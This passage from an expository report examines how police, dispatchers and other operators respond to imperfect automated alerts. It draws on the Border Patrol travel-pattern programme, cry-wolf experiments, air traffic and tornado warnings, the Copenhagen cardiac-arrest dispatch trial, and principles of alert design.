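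### Drivers stopped because of their route

A more recent kind of alert is triggered by a car's travel pattern rather than by an event or a wanted person. Networks of number-plate cameras record where cars have been, and software searches these records for journeys that resemble those of smugglers. Tau and Burke (2025) report in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, that the US Border Patrol has built a programme that does this across much of the country. An algorithm flags cars based on their origin, destination and route, and agents may then ask local police to stop them.

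The local officer looks for a traffic offence to justify the stop. Some officers call these "wall" stops, because the traffic offence walls off the real reason from the driver. In February 2025, after a request from the Border Patrol, an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped delivery driver Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The officer found no contraband but arrested him over the cash he was carrying. His employer said the cash came from customers, and prosecutors never charged him.

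The best-documented case is that of Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment near Houston. In March 2022, he drove towards the Mexican border, stayed overnight, met a colleague and drove home. Joel Babb, a deputy in Bexar County, received a tip about Schott's truck through a WhatsApp group. Babb testified that it came from a man he knew only as "Kiki", according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. Babb stopped Schott for crossing the line at the edge of the road, though Schott's lawyers say trial evidence showed he had stayed in his lane. Deputies held him for 76 minutes and searched the truck but found nothing illegal. In September 2026, a federal jury found the county liable and awarded Schott $76, or $1 for each minute he was held.

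Babb could not check the alert because he did not know which journeys the software treated as suspicious or how often it was right, and he barely knew who had sent the tip. The officers who went to Kenwood High School had a picture they could have looked at, but a deputy with a tip about a route can only stop the car and search it.

Grace Knowles, from Virginia, had a similar experience in September 2025 while driving to Florida. An officer stopped her for spending too long in the left lane, then questioned her about her travels and showed her a map of the places where cameras had recorded her car. The map had no record of her visit to New Orleans, so he doubted that she had been there until she produced a museum pamphlet, according to Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive*. He seems to have overlooked that a gap in the record may only mean that the car did not pass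 a camera. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, published her account in an October 2026 report but could not identify the software.

Some drivers cannot find out whether software had anything to do with their stop. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance* (2026) describes a driver named Ferranti, who is convinced that an automated alert led to his stop in Nebraska. A lawyer who reviewed the records said they were consistent with an alert, but also with an officer looking up where the car had been.

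Police forces may soon have more alerts of this kind. Flock Safety, whose plate cameras many American police forces use, has begun offering a function that alerts police to suspicious movement patterns. Stanley (2025) objects to this function in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*. Software can also search behaviour other than routes. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cites a report that the Department of Homeland Security has flagged people for stops because of their financial activity.

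These are all individual accounts, mostly from drivers, their lawyers or campaigners. Innocent drivers have more reason to publicize a stop than people who were carrying drugs, so the accounts cannot show how often the alerts are wrong. According to Pplware's *Como redes de câmaras inteligentes já ajudam a polícia a identificar condutores*, officers in an Oklahoma case found about 41 kilograms of methamphetamine after looking up a driver's past locations, but a judge excluded the drugs as evidence because the officers had no warrant for the lookup and no good reason to prolong the stop.

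People who worked with the Border Patrol's programme disagree about its success. One former agent told Tau and Burke that he found contraband in 85 percent of his stops once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere in the agency knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

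Travel patterns alone are hard to believe as the source of the 85 percent figure, because so few cars carry contraband. Suppose that 1 car in 1,000 on a highway does, and that a quick trip to the border and back is 10 times as common among those cars as among the rest. Then only about 1 percent of the cars with that pattern will carry contraband. To reach 85 percent, the pattern would have to be about 5,700 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. An experienced agent may get closer to 85 percent by using other information too, but then the result is only partly due to the software.

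An alert about a route is also unusually hard to prove wrong. If police answer a gunshot alert and find a child with a firework, they know that the software made a mistake. But Schott did drive towards the border and back overnight. An empty truck shows only that he was not smuggling on that trip, and an officer who trusts the system can still conclude that he is a smuggler who was travelling without a load.

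### Following advice that fits

Experiments suggest that whether police officers follow software's advice depends on what they already think. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which advises officers where to go or what to do next. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement much more than those that contradicted it. Explaining the recommendations made no measurable difference to their trust.

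Officers are sometimes right to ignore advice they disagree with. Suppose an officer thinks a suspect is three times as likely to have gone north as south, and the system, which is right twice as often as it is wrong, recommends south. The odds are still 3 to 2 in favour of north, so the officer should ignore the advice. But an officer who follows the system only when it agrees with them would do just as well without it, because its advice can never correct a wrong guess about where the suspect went.

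Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for both deference and selective use of advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers took this as a lack of automation bias, but people may trust both too much. Howard and colleagues' volunteers would also have shown no automation bias by this measure, because labels from a computer and a person shifted their judgements of faces equally.

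In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people also used advice selectively. They followed negative advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more careful, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. One positive result from two experiments is weak evidence that people generally use advice selectively.

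These results may differ from those of the earlier face experiments because the tasks differ. Someone comparing two strangers' faces usually has no prior opinion, so a label on the screen can easily sway their judgement. Officers deciding which driver to stop or which street to patrol weigh an alert against their experience, habits and sometimes prejudices. A police force that worries only about officers trusting alerts blindly will therefore overlook the correct alerts they dismiss because the person does not look like a suspect to them.

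Officers who trust alerts selectively can also make the results of fair software unfair. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly flags 100 people from each of two ethnic groups. If officers act on 80 of the alerts about the group they already suspect and 40 of those about the other, the first group suffers twice as many wrongful stops. Testing the software would not reveal this difference, and the force could detect it only if officers also recorded the alerts they dismissed.

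## How repeated false alarms and missed events change the response

Officers also judge an alert by how earlier ones turned out. An officer who has answered ten gunshot alerts and found nothing each time may drive more slowly to the eleventh or cut the search short. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Missed events can damage trust in a different way, because people who discover one may stop assuming that no alert means no trouble and start watching for trouble themselves.

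### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting when a system issues an alert, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it stays silent. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral thesis on how people use fallible alerting systems, attributes the distinction to work that Meyer published in 2001 and 2004. Compliance should depend on precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct.

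In Schuler's example, a system examines 100 cases, 40 of which are real events. It detects 32 of them, misses 8, and issues 24 false alerts. Its precision is therefore 32 out of 56, or 57 percent, and 36 of the 44 cases without an alert, or 82 percent, are correctly left unflagged. If the provider halved the false alerts without missing any more events, precision would rise to 73 percent, but the share of unflagged cases that are correct would rise only to 86 percent. People using the improved system would have good reason to comply more readily with its alerts, but little reason to rely more on the absence of an alert.

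In a city, the absence of an alert is almost always correct because the events these systems look for are rare. If a camera scans 100,000 faces and misses one wanted person, the absence of an alert is wrong about once in 100,000 scans, and nobody is likely to find out. Police may therefore trust the lack of an alert too much. For example, a dispatcher might give a resident's report of gunfire lower priority because the sensors had detected nothing.

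### Two detectors in series

Signal detection theory, used earlier to describe how people compare faces, can also describe a person and a machine working in sequence. The software sends the person only the cases that score above its threshold, and the person responds only to those that also exceed their own threshold.

Where should the person set that second threshold? Let p be the precision of the alerts, and let L be the strength of the person's own evidence, meaning how many times as likely that evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. With C_false and C_miss again standing for the costs of a false alert and a missed event, acting is the cheaper choice when

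L > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − p) / p

If the two costs are equal and half of the alerts are correct, any evidence that favours a real event is enough. If only one alert in ten is correct, the evidence has to be nine times as likely under a real event. In the bell-curve model used for faces, where d′ measures how well the person can tell real events from others, the threshold is

c = d′/2 + ln(L_min) / d′

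where L_min is the smallest L that justifies acting. For an officer with a d′ of 2, the fall in precision from 50 to 10 percent moves c from 1 to about 2.1. The table shows the result for two invented settings of the same software.

| Software threshold | Events detected | Precision | Correct alerts the officer accepts | Events that get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 50% | 84% | 67% |
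| Low | 95% | 10% | 46% | 44% |

With a lower threshold, the software detects more events, but the police respond to fewer of them. In this example, that is because the officer has adjusted to alerts that are usually wrong, not because the officer is tired or careless.

Whether that adjustment is a mistake depends on how much worse it is to miss an event than to make a wasted trip. If it is nine times as bad, the officer should go on accepting 84 percent of correct alerts, and 80 percent of events will get a response. But officers experience the wasted trips themselves, while an ignored shooting mostly harms the victim, so officers could easily end up with a higher threshold for responding than the city would want.

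People also combine their own judgement with a machine's less efficiently than these formulas assume. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received a verdict and an estimate of its certainty from a fairly accurate aid (d′ = 3). They used it so poorly that they gained much less than pairs of people do when working together.

### False alerts and misses in the laboratory

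Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms and misses directly. They published the experiment as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that used a synthesized voice to announce failures it detected.

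Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent. One aid's errors were all false alerts, and the other's were all missed failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed failures | Average response time | Students' d′ |
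|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alerts | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid issued false alerts did worse than students with no aid. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to correct alerts, probably because they checked the gauge before pressing the key, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed failures but never issued a false alert. The students who received false alerts still accepted 93 percent of correct alerts, so the main loss was time. They also accepted about a third of the false ones.

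More surprisingly, students whose aid issued false alerts tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, even in trials where the aid issued no alert and nothing went wrong. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid issued an alert. False alerts had apparently reduced both their reliance and their compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alerts may damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. The frequent interruptions may also have made it harder to concentrate on tracking.

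This experiment was small, with eight students per group, and the researchers excluded one student for unusually poor tracking. Another experiment from about the same time suggests the opposite. According to Schuler, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better when the aid produced four false alerts for every miss than when the two errors were equally common. False alerts are therefore not always the more harmful error, and a moderate number may be acceptable if it reduces misses.

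### The 70 percent threshold

Wickens and Dixon reviewed experiments of this kind in 2007 to find out when an imperfect aid becomes worse than none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains the review's method. The review covered 35 comparisons from 16 studies. Each comparison was scored positive if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, negative if they did significantly worse, and zero otherwise. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

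Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, measuring the size of each difference instead of only whether it was significant. Their fitted line crossed zero at 65 percent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

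In these reviews, reliability means the share of all cases the system gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The 70 percent threshold is therefore almost useless for police alerts. If 10 of 100,000 passers-by are wanted, a camera that never issued an alert would be 99.99 percent reliable. The system in the earlier example, which found 9 of the 10 but flagged 100 other people, would score lower, at 99.9 percent. Rein and colleagues also looked for a minimum precision below which an aid does harm, but their data showed no clear relationship between precision and benefit.

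### When people can check an alert

Precision affects what people do with an alert, though no single cut-off separates useful systems from harmful ones. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. For every 10-point rise in precision, the share of alerts that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. People checked alerts more often when precision was low, and below about 70 percent they checked more often than they followed blindly. However, only three of the studies measured how often people checked.

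Letting people check alerts can prevent much of the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of alerts that were real ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Participants who could not check alerts ignored many of them when that share was low. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But they started ignoring alerts again when the researchers made their other task more demanding.

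This last result suggests a risk for police control rooms. A dispatcher may check a doubtful alert on a quiet morning but dismiss a similar one on a Saturday night, when several things are more likely to be happening at once.

### From the laboratory to the street

Police officers differ from these participants in ways that could strengthen or weaken the cry-wolf effect. In the joystick experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students always learned whether they had been right. Officers who find nothing after a gunshot alert usually never learn whether someone fired a gun. In Chicago, officers recorded evidence of a gun crime for only about one in nine alerts with a known outcome. Even if many of the other alerts were for real gunfire, officers' trust probably depends on what they find, so a fairly precise system can seem unreliable to them.

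Missed events are likely to have less effect in the street than in the laboratory, because officers rarely hear about them. The students knew about every miss by the end of the trial. They also had a gauge to watch, which patrol officers do not, and those whose aid missed failures learned to watch it so closely that they caught about 95 percent of the failures the aid missed.

Events are also much rarer in police work, and an officer who ignores a real shooting may face discipline or leave someone to die, whereas a student who responds slowly loses only a small bonus. Chicago officers had to search after every alert, so they could not openly ignore one. If they became less compliant, they would probably drive slowly or rush the search, which is harder to measure than a missing key press.

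### Air traffic controllers

People whose job is to respond to alerts may keep responding even after many false ones. Air traffic control systems issue a conflict alert when they predict that two aircraft will soon come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts and found that 45 percent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across control centres.

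Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. However, there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. They seem to have ignored alerts that needed no response. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, because they had already seen the problem on their radar. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, shows that the comparison covered only five facilities, too few to rule out a modest effect.

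The study also shows that counting unanswered alerts is a poor test, because an auditor who does not know which alerts were true could mistake good judgement for neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an earlier report on American facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

Air traffic controllers can judge an alert more easily than patrol officers can, because they can watch the aircraft before, during and after it. An officer who receives a gunshot alert has usually not heard the sound and cannot replay the event on the way there. Facial recognition operators are more like controllers, because they can compare the two pictures before acting.

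### Tornado warnings

Evidence from tornado warnings is more worrying, though it concerns the public rather than professionals. About 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 across areas with different false alarm rates to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that a tornado was more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average rate of false alarms.

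People may stop taking shelter after several false warnings, which would explain the result, but the study measured casualties, not what people did when they heard a warning. Places with more false warnings may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys that asked 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States about their behaviour. A county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether residents reported taking protective action. Residents had little idea what that share was and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false warnings were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings notice the false ones and also act on the rest.

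Surveys can also mislead, because people may say they took shelter when they did not. The two studies leave the size of the effect uncertain, but Lim and colleagues' result makes it harder to accept that residents stay out of shelters because they have calculated the odds of a false alarm. If residents do not know how often local warnings are false, something else must be keeping them from taking shelter, perhaps the memory of a single false warning.

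Forecasters have nevertheless acted on the concern. Simmons told the Monitor that their skill had not changed in recent years but that they were using a higher threshold for issuing warnings. This led to fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. A higher threshold saves lives only if people respond to the remaining warnings well enough to make up for those they no longer receive.

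### The Copenhagen emergency-call trial

The best test of an alert in a real control room comes from medicine. When someone's heart stops, an emergency dispatcher has to recognize it from the caller's description and explain how to give chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen do this more often and sooner.

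The software analyzed calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system could show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The centre received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 of these as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of the flagged calls were eligible for the trial. A computer randomly assigned each eligible call either to a group in which the dispatcher saw the alert or to a control group in which the system recorded the time of the alert but did not display it.

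The researchers then removed false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognized by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

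None of the differences was statistically significant. The software detected the cardiac arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized them, but seeing the alert did not make dispatchers faster. In 22 cases, a dispatcher had a correct alert on the screen and still did not recognize the arrest.

One reason the alert changed so little is that most alerts were false. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 percent for the dispatchers. But only 17.8 percent of the calls it flagged were real arrests, compared with 55.8 percent of those the dispatchers suspected. A dispatcher who saw an alert therefore had good reason to expect it to be wrong and to wait for the caller to say more.

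Blomberg and colleagues also thought that they should have trained the dispatchers better and built more confidence in the software. A later paper, *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that the tool did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher could not tell whether it had reacted to a description of the patient's breathing or to something irrelevant. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so the alerts may have taught them to recognize cardiac arrests better without an alert, which would have made the two groups more alike.

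The trial also had little room to find a benefit. It included only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, which were probably the more obvious ones, and dispatchers already recognized 90.5 percent of those without an alert. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have raised the rate by only 9.5 points. It also included fewer cases than the 712 planned. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with the alert, so it may have helped somewhat.

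If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests across the two groups, but this would have required 1,519 extra emergency ambulance responses, an increase of 2.7 percent. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognized. Since a patient in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, many people would accept those extra responses if the ambulances were available. The alerts' low precision can explain why dispatchers hesitated, but it doesn't show that they were right to hesitate.

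The trial does not show that false alerts reduced the dispatchers' trust. The researchers varied whether an alert appeared, but not how many false ones a dispatcher had already seen. The whole centre received only about five visible alerts a day, roughly four of them false, so each dispatcher may have seen too few to become tired of them. The system stored the time of every alert and whether the dispatcher followed it. These records could show whether compliance fell over the 16 months, but the published results do not include that comparison.

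*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from November 2025, says that AI-assisted dispatch is in use around the world and that up to a quarter of cardiac arrests go unrecognized in the first call. It also cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls. Such an analysis can show what the software would have detected, but not whether dispatchers would have acted on its alerts, which the trial showed to be a separate problem.

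### Measuring the effect on police

None of these studies measured how police officers' responses change as false alerts accumulate. The air traffic study compared control centres during a single period, and the Copenhagen trial compared calls with and without a visible alert. Research on gunshot detection in Chicago and Kansas City measured average response times, which could hide a gradual slowdown among officers who had answered many fruitless alerts.

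A police force could investigate how false alarms affect officers' responses with records it may already keep. For each officer, it would need the number of recent alerts that turned up nothing, how long they took to set off for the next alert, how long they searched, and what they found. It should compare officers on similar shifts in the same district, because places with many alerts that turn up nothing may also have busier patrols. Otherwise, a delay caused by a shortage of cars could look like a loss of trust in the alerts.

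The force would also need a way to tell which alerts were real without relying on the officers' searches. An officer who expects to find nothing may search less carefully and miss a cartridge case. The alert is then recorded as unconfirmed, which makes the system look less precise and gives the officer another reason to hurry the next search. Cases where a wounded person later arrived at a hospital could provide an independent check, though only for shootings that hit someone.

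## Designing alerts that people can judge

Police were answering false alarms long before cities bought AI. A burglar alarm goes off when the owner mistypes the code, a dog crosses the motion sensor or the wind rattles a door. In American cities, officers have typically found no sign of a break-in at well over 90 percent of the alarms they answered. If that share is 98 percent, they answer 50 alarms for each break-in they find. Police usually count the other 49 alarms as false, although a few are unconfirmed rather than false, because a burglar who fled when the siren sounded may leave no trace.

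In December 2000, Salt Lake City's police stopped answering burglar alarms unless someone at the scene, usually a private guard, had verified the break-in. They kept answering panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off. Police trips to alarms fell by about 90%, and several other cities adopted similar rules. Alarm companies objected that they had to pay for guards and that victims of real burglaries would wait longer. Many preferred the cheaper option of having monitoring-centre staff phone two numbers before calling the police. Staff can learn by phone that an owner mistyped the code, but not whether someone has broken into a locked shop at night.

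The American industry has since begun to grade alarms by how much evidence supports them. In 2023, The Monitoring Association, a trade body, published AVS-01, a standard that sorts alarms into five levels.

| Level | What the monitoring centre knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reason to call the police |
| 1 | Little or nothing beyond the alarm itself |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably is, but their intention is unclear |
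| 3 | Someone is threatening property |
| 4 | Someone is threatening life |

Each police force decides how to respond to each level of the scale. The scale suits burglar alarms better than gun-detection cameras because it combines how serious a threat is with how certain it is. When nobody has checked an image of a possible gun, the threat is extremely serious if real, but the alert is very likely to be wrong. A weapon alert should show seriousness and certainty separately, or a dispatcher may mistake one for the other.

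### Alerts in more than one grade

A yes-or-no alert hides whether a sound barely passed the threshold or passed it easily. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) includes a formula for the most that a person and a machine can achieve together. If their sensitivities are d′_person and d′_machine, and their errors are unrelated, the limit is

d′_best = √(d′_person² + d′_machine²)

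With sensitivities of 1.5 and 2, a person and a machine can reach a combined sensitivity of at most 2.5. To reach that limit, the person must see the machine's full score and weigh it correctly. If the machine gives only a yes-or-no answer, their combined sensitivity is usually lower.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested whether a few grades could recover some of this loss. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students did sums to order supplies while an automatic inspector flagged 68 of every 100 containers as faulty. Only 43 percent of the flagged containers were faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one and could not inspect it themselves.

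One group saw only red alerts. A second group saw red alerts that were right 88 percent of the time and yellow ones that were right 29 percent of the time. A third group also saw amber alerts, which were right 50 percent of the time, leaving yellow alerts that were right only 18 percent of the time. The researchers told all the students these percentages. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the students' average responses and the precision of each colour.

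| Alerts | Alerts answered, of 68 | Faulty containers repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Grading significantly reduced needless repairs but not missed faults. Students with two colours answered every red alert and ignored 40 of the 52 yellow ones, about 12 of which would have been real faults. They were right to do so under the game's rules, which deducted two points for either a missed fault or a needless repair. A city that considers a missed shooting much worse than a wasted trip would not want its dispatchers to ignore most yellow alerts. It would have to attach an instruction to each grade, such as sending a car to a red alert and checking nearby cameras and emergency calls after a yellow one.

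Graded alerts may not be necessary. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared them with a plain alarm that had a stricter threshold. The stricter alarm missed more events, but people using it missed the fewest overall, apparently because they took its alerts more seriously. A deployer should therefore try a stricter threshold before paying for a system with more grades.

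The advantage of grading also depends on how easily people can check an alert. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found the best results when people had graded alerts and could look at the data behind them. With yes-or-no alerts, checking the data improved people's decisions but hurt their performance on their other task. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) found that graded alerts had no advantage over yes-or-no alerts when checking was harder.

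### Showing the picture or the sound

People cannot correct an alert if they receive only a few words. Everyone who has to act on the alert, including the officer in the car, should therefore receive the image or recording with it. A close-up should come with the whole frame, because the surroundings may show what the object is.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people spot facial recognition errors by eye. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched, without revealing the software's result. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, including three that did show the same person. The false matches had three levels of difficulty, from the easiest, which would pass a threshold allowing 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons, to the hardest, which would pass one allowing only 1 in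 100,000.

The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but they did worse on those that had passed the stricter thresholds. A police force that raises its threshold will therefore send its reviewers fewer false matches, but the remaining ones will be harder to spot. This makes the stricter threshold in Zirk and colleagues' experiment a limited model for facial recognition, since its students had no faces to compare.

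Reviewers also caught more errors from some of the four algorithms than from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer could use this kind of test to choose software whose mistakes people can spot. The test would need more pairs, however, because each algorithm contributed only three to each band, so one unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could change the ranking.

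Showing people the evidence is different from adding the software's explanation of it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and members of the public about 76 percent. People who saw no suggestion did better. Wrong suggestions still misled people when the AI also gave its reasons or highlighted parts of the text.

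Police may nevertheless like explanations. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with six police agencies on a tool that searches video from patrol robots for 38 kinds of event. Nine professionals who evaluated it reported less manual work and more confidence when a language model explained what it had found, but they worried about false alarms and privacy. An explanation such as "holding a dark handgun" is still the software's guess, worded more persuasively. Greater confidence is therefore welcome only if the explanations are right, and interviews cannot establish that.

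### Asking for a judgement first

A reviewer who sees the software's assessment first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that found officials disagree with the program 3.2 percent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials see the program's assessment before they click to confirm or change it, and the screen does not show how often the program is wrong.

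Agudo and colleagues reversed that order in an experiment with 150 people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An AI system then gave the wrong verdict. Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, while the others had to give their own first. The wrong verdict misled people more when they saw it first. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when people judged the carbohydrates in a meal, but some still followed bad advice after giving their own answer.

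Hua and colleagues' volunteers also judged each pair of faces before seeing the system's answer, and its errors still made them less accurate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people moved towards an AI's advice when they estimated quantities in pathology images:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

People gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, so someone who first estimated 40 percent and then saw the AI's 60 percent would settle at about 50. Time pressure appeared to increase that weight, which is a concern for reviewers who have seconds to decide.

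Judging first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which most participants kept their own prediction after seeing a program's estimate. This helps when the program is wrong but wastes good advice when it is right. The benefit for police therefore depends on how often reviewers can outperform the software at the particular task.

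The method is awkward to apply to alerts, because the appearance of an alert already reveals the software's verdict. A provider can still hide the score, the coloured box around the object and the label "gunshot" until the reviewer has answered. It can also mix in sounds and pictures that the software rejected, so that reviewers can't infer the verdict from being shown an item. Both steps take time, and the second gives reviewers extra cases to judge. Staff at a gunshot centre with a minute to spare might accept the delay and extra work more easily than an officer standing near a facial recognition van.

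### Saying what nobody knows yet

Officers in the patrol car cannot learn of a reviewer's doubts if the reviewer never writes them down. An alert should therefore list what remains unknown, such as whether the object is real, whether anyone has heard shots and whether the person is still there. It should also show how often recent alerts of the same kind were correct. The students in the colour experiment had those figures, so a dispatcher who sees only colours has less help than they did.

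Careful wording alone may not be enough. The dispatcher in Taylor's simulator told officers only that the man *might* have a gun, and most of them still shot him. They seem to have given more weight to the word "gun" than to "might". A list of unknowns should help most when it shows the officer how to resolve one of them, such as by opening the attached picture.

Reviewers also need a way to express doubt. Edakoth and colleagues let volunteers choose from seven answers, from "absolutely certain" that the faces belonged to different people to "absolutely certain" that they matched, with "I am not sure" in the middle. They then calculated the results for the six possible cut-offs between those answers. A city could do the same and choose a cut-off by weighing the consequences of false alerts against those of missed events, instead of leaving each reviewer to decide privately how much doubt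 is too much.

### How many alerts one person can handle

The remaining design choices rest mostly on engineering practice. Chemical plants and refineries have long experience with too many alarms, and the international standard IEC 62682 covers how to manage them. It defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator. Baltimore County's alerts to principals "for awareness purposes" would not have qualified under that definition.

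The standard also suggests targets for each operator. About one alarm every 10 minutes is probably acceptable, about two is the most someone can manage over a long period, and more than 10 is a flood. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports that 275 alarms were active during the 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery, and 87 percent of them had high priority. It also cites advice from a British engineering association that only 5 percent of alarms should have high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low.

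People cope with too many alarms by ignoring most of them. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1972 study in which skilled operators who received seven alarms at once never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* reviews research on nuclear control rooms that found operators' ways of working varied more as the number of alarms rose.

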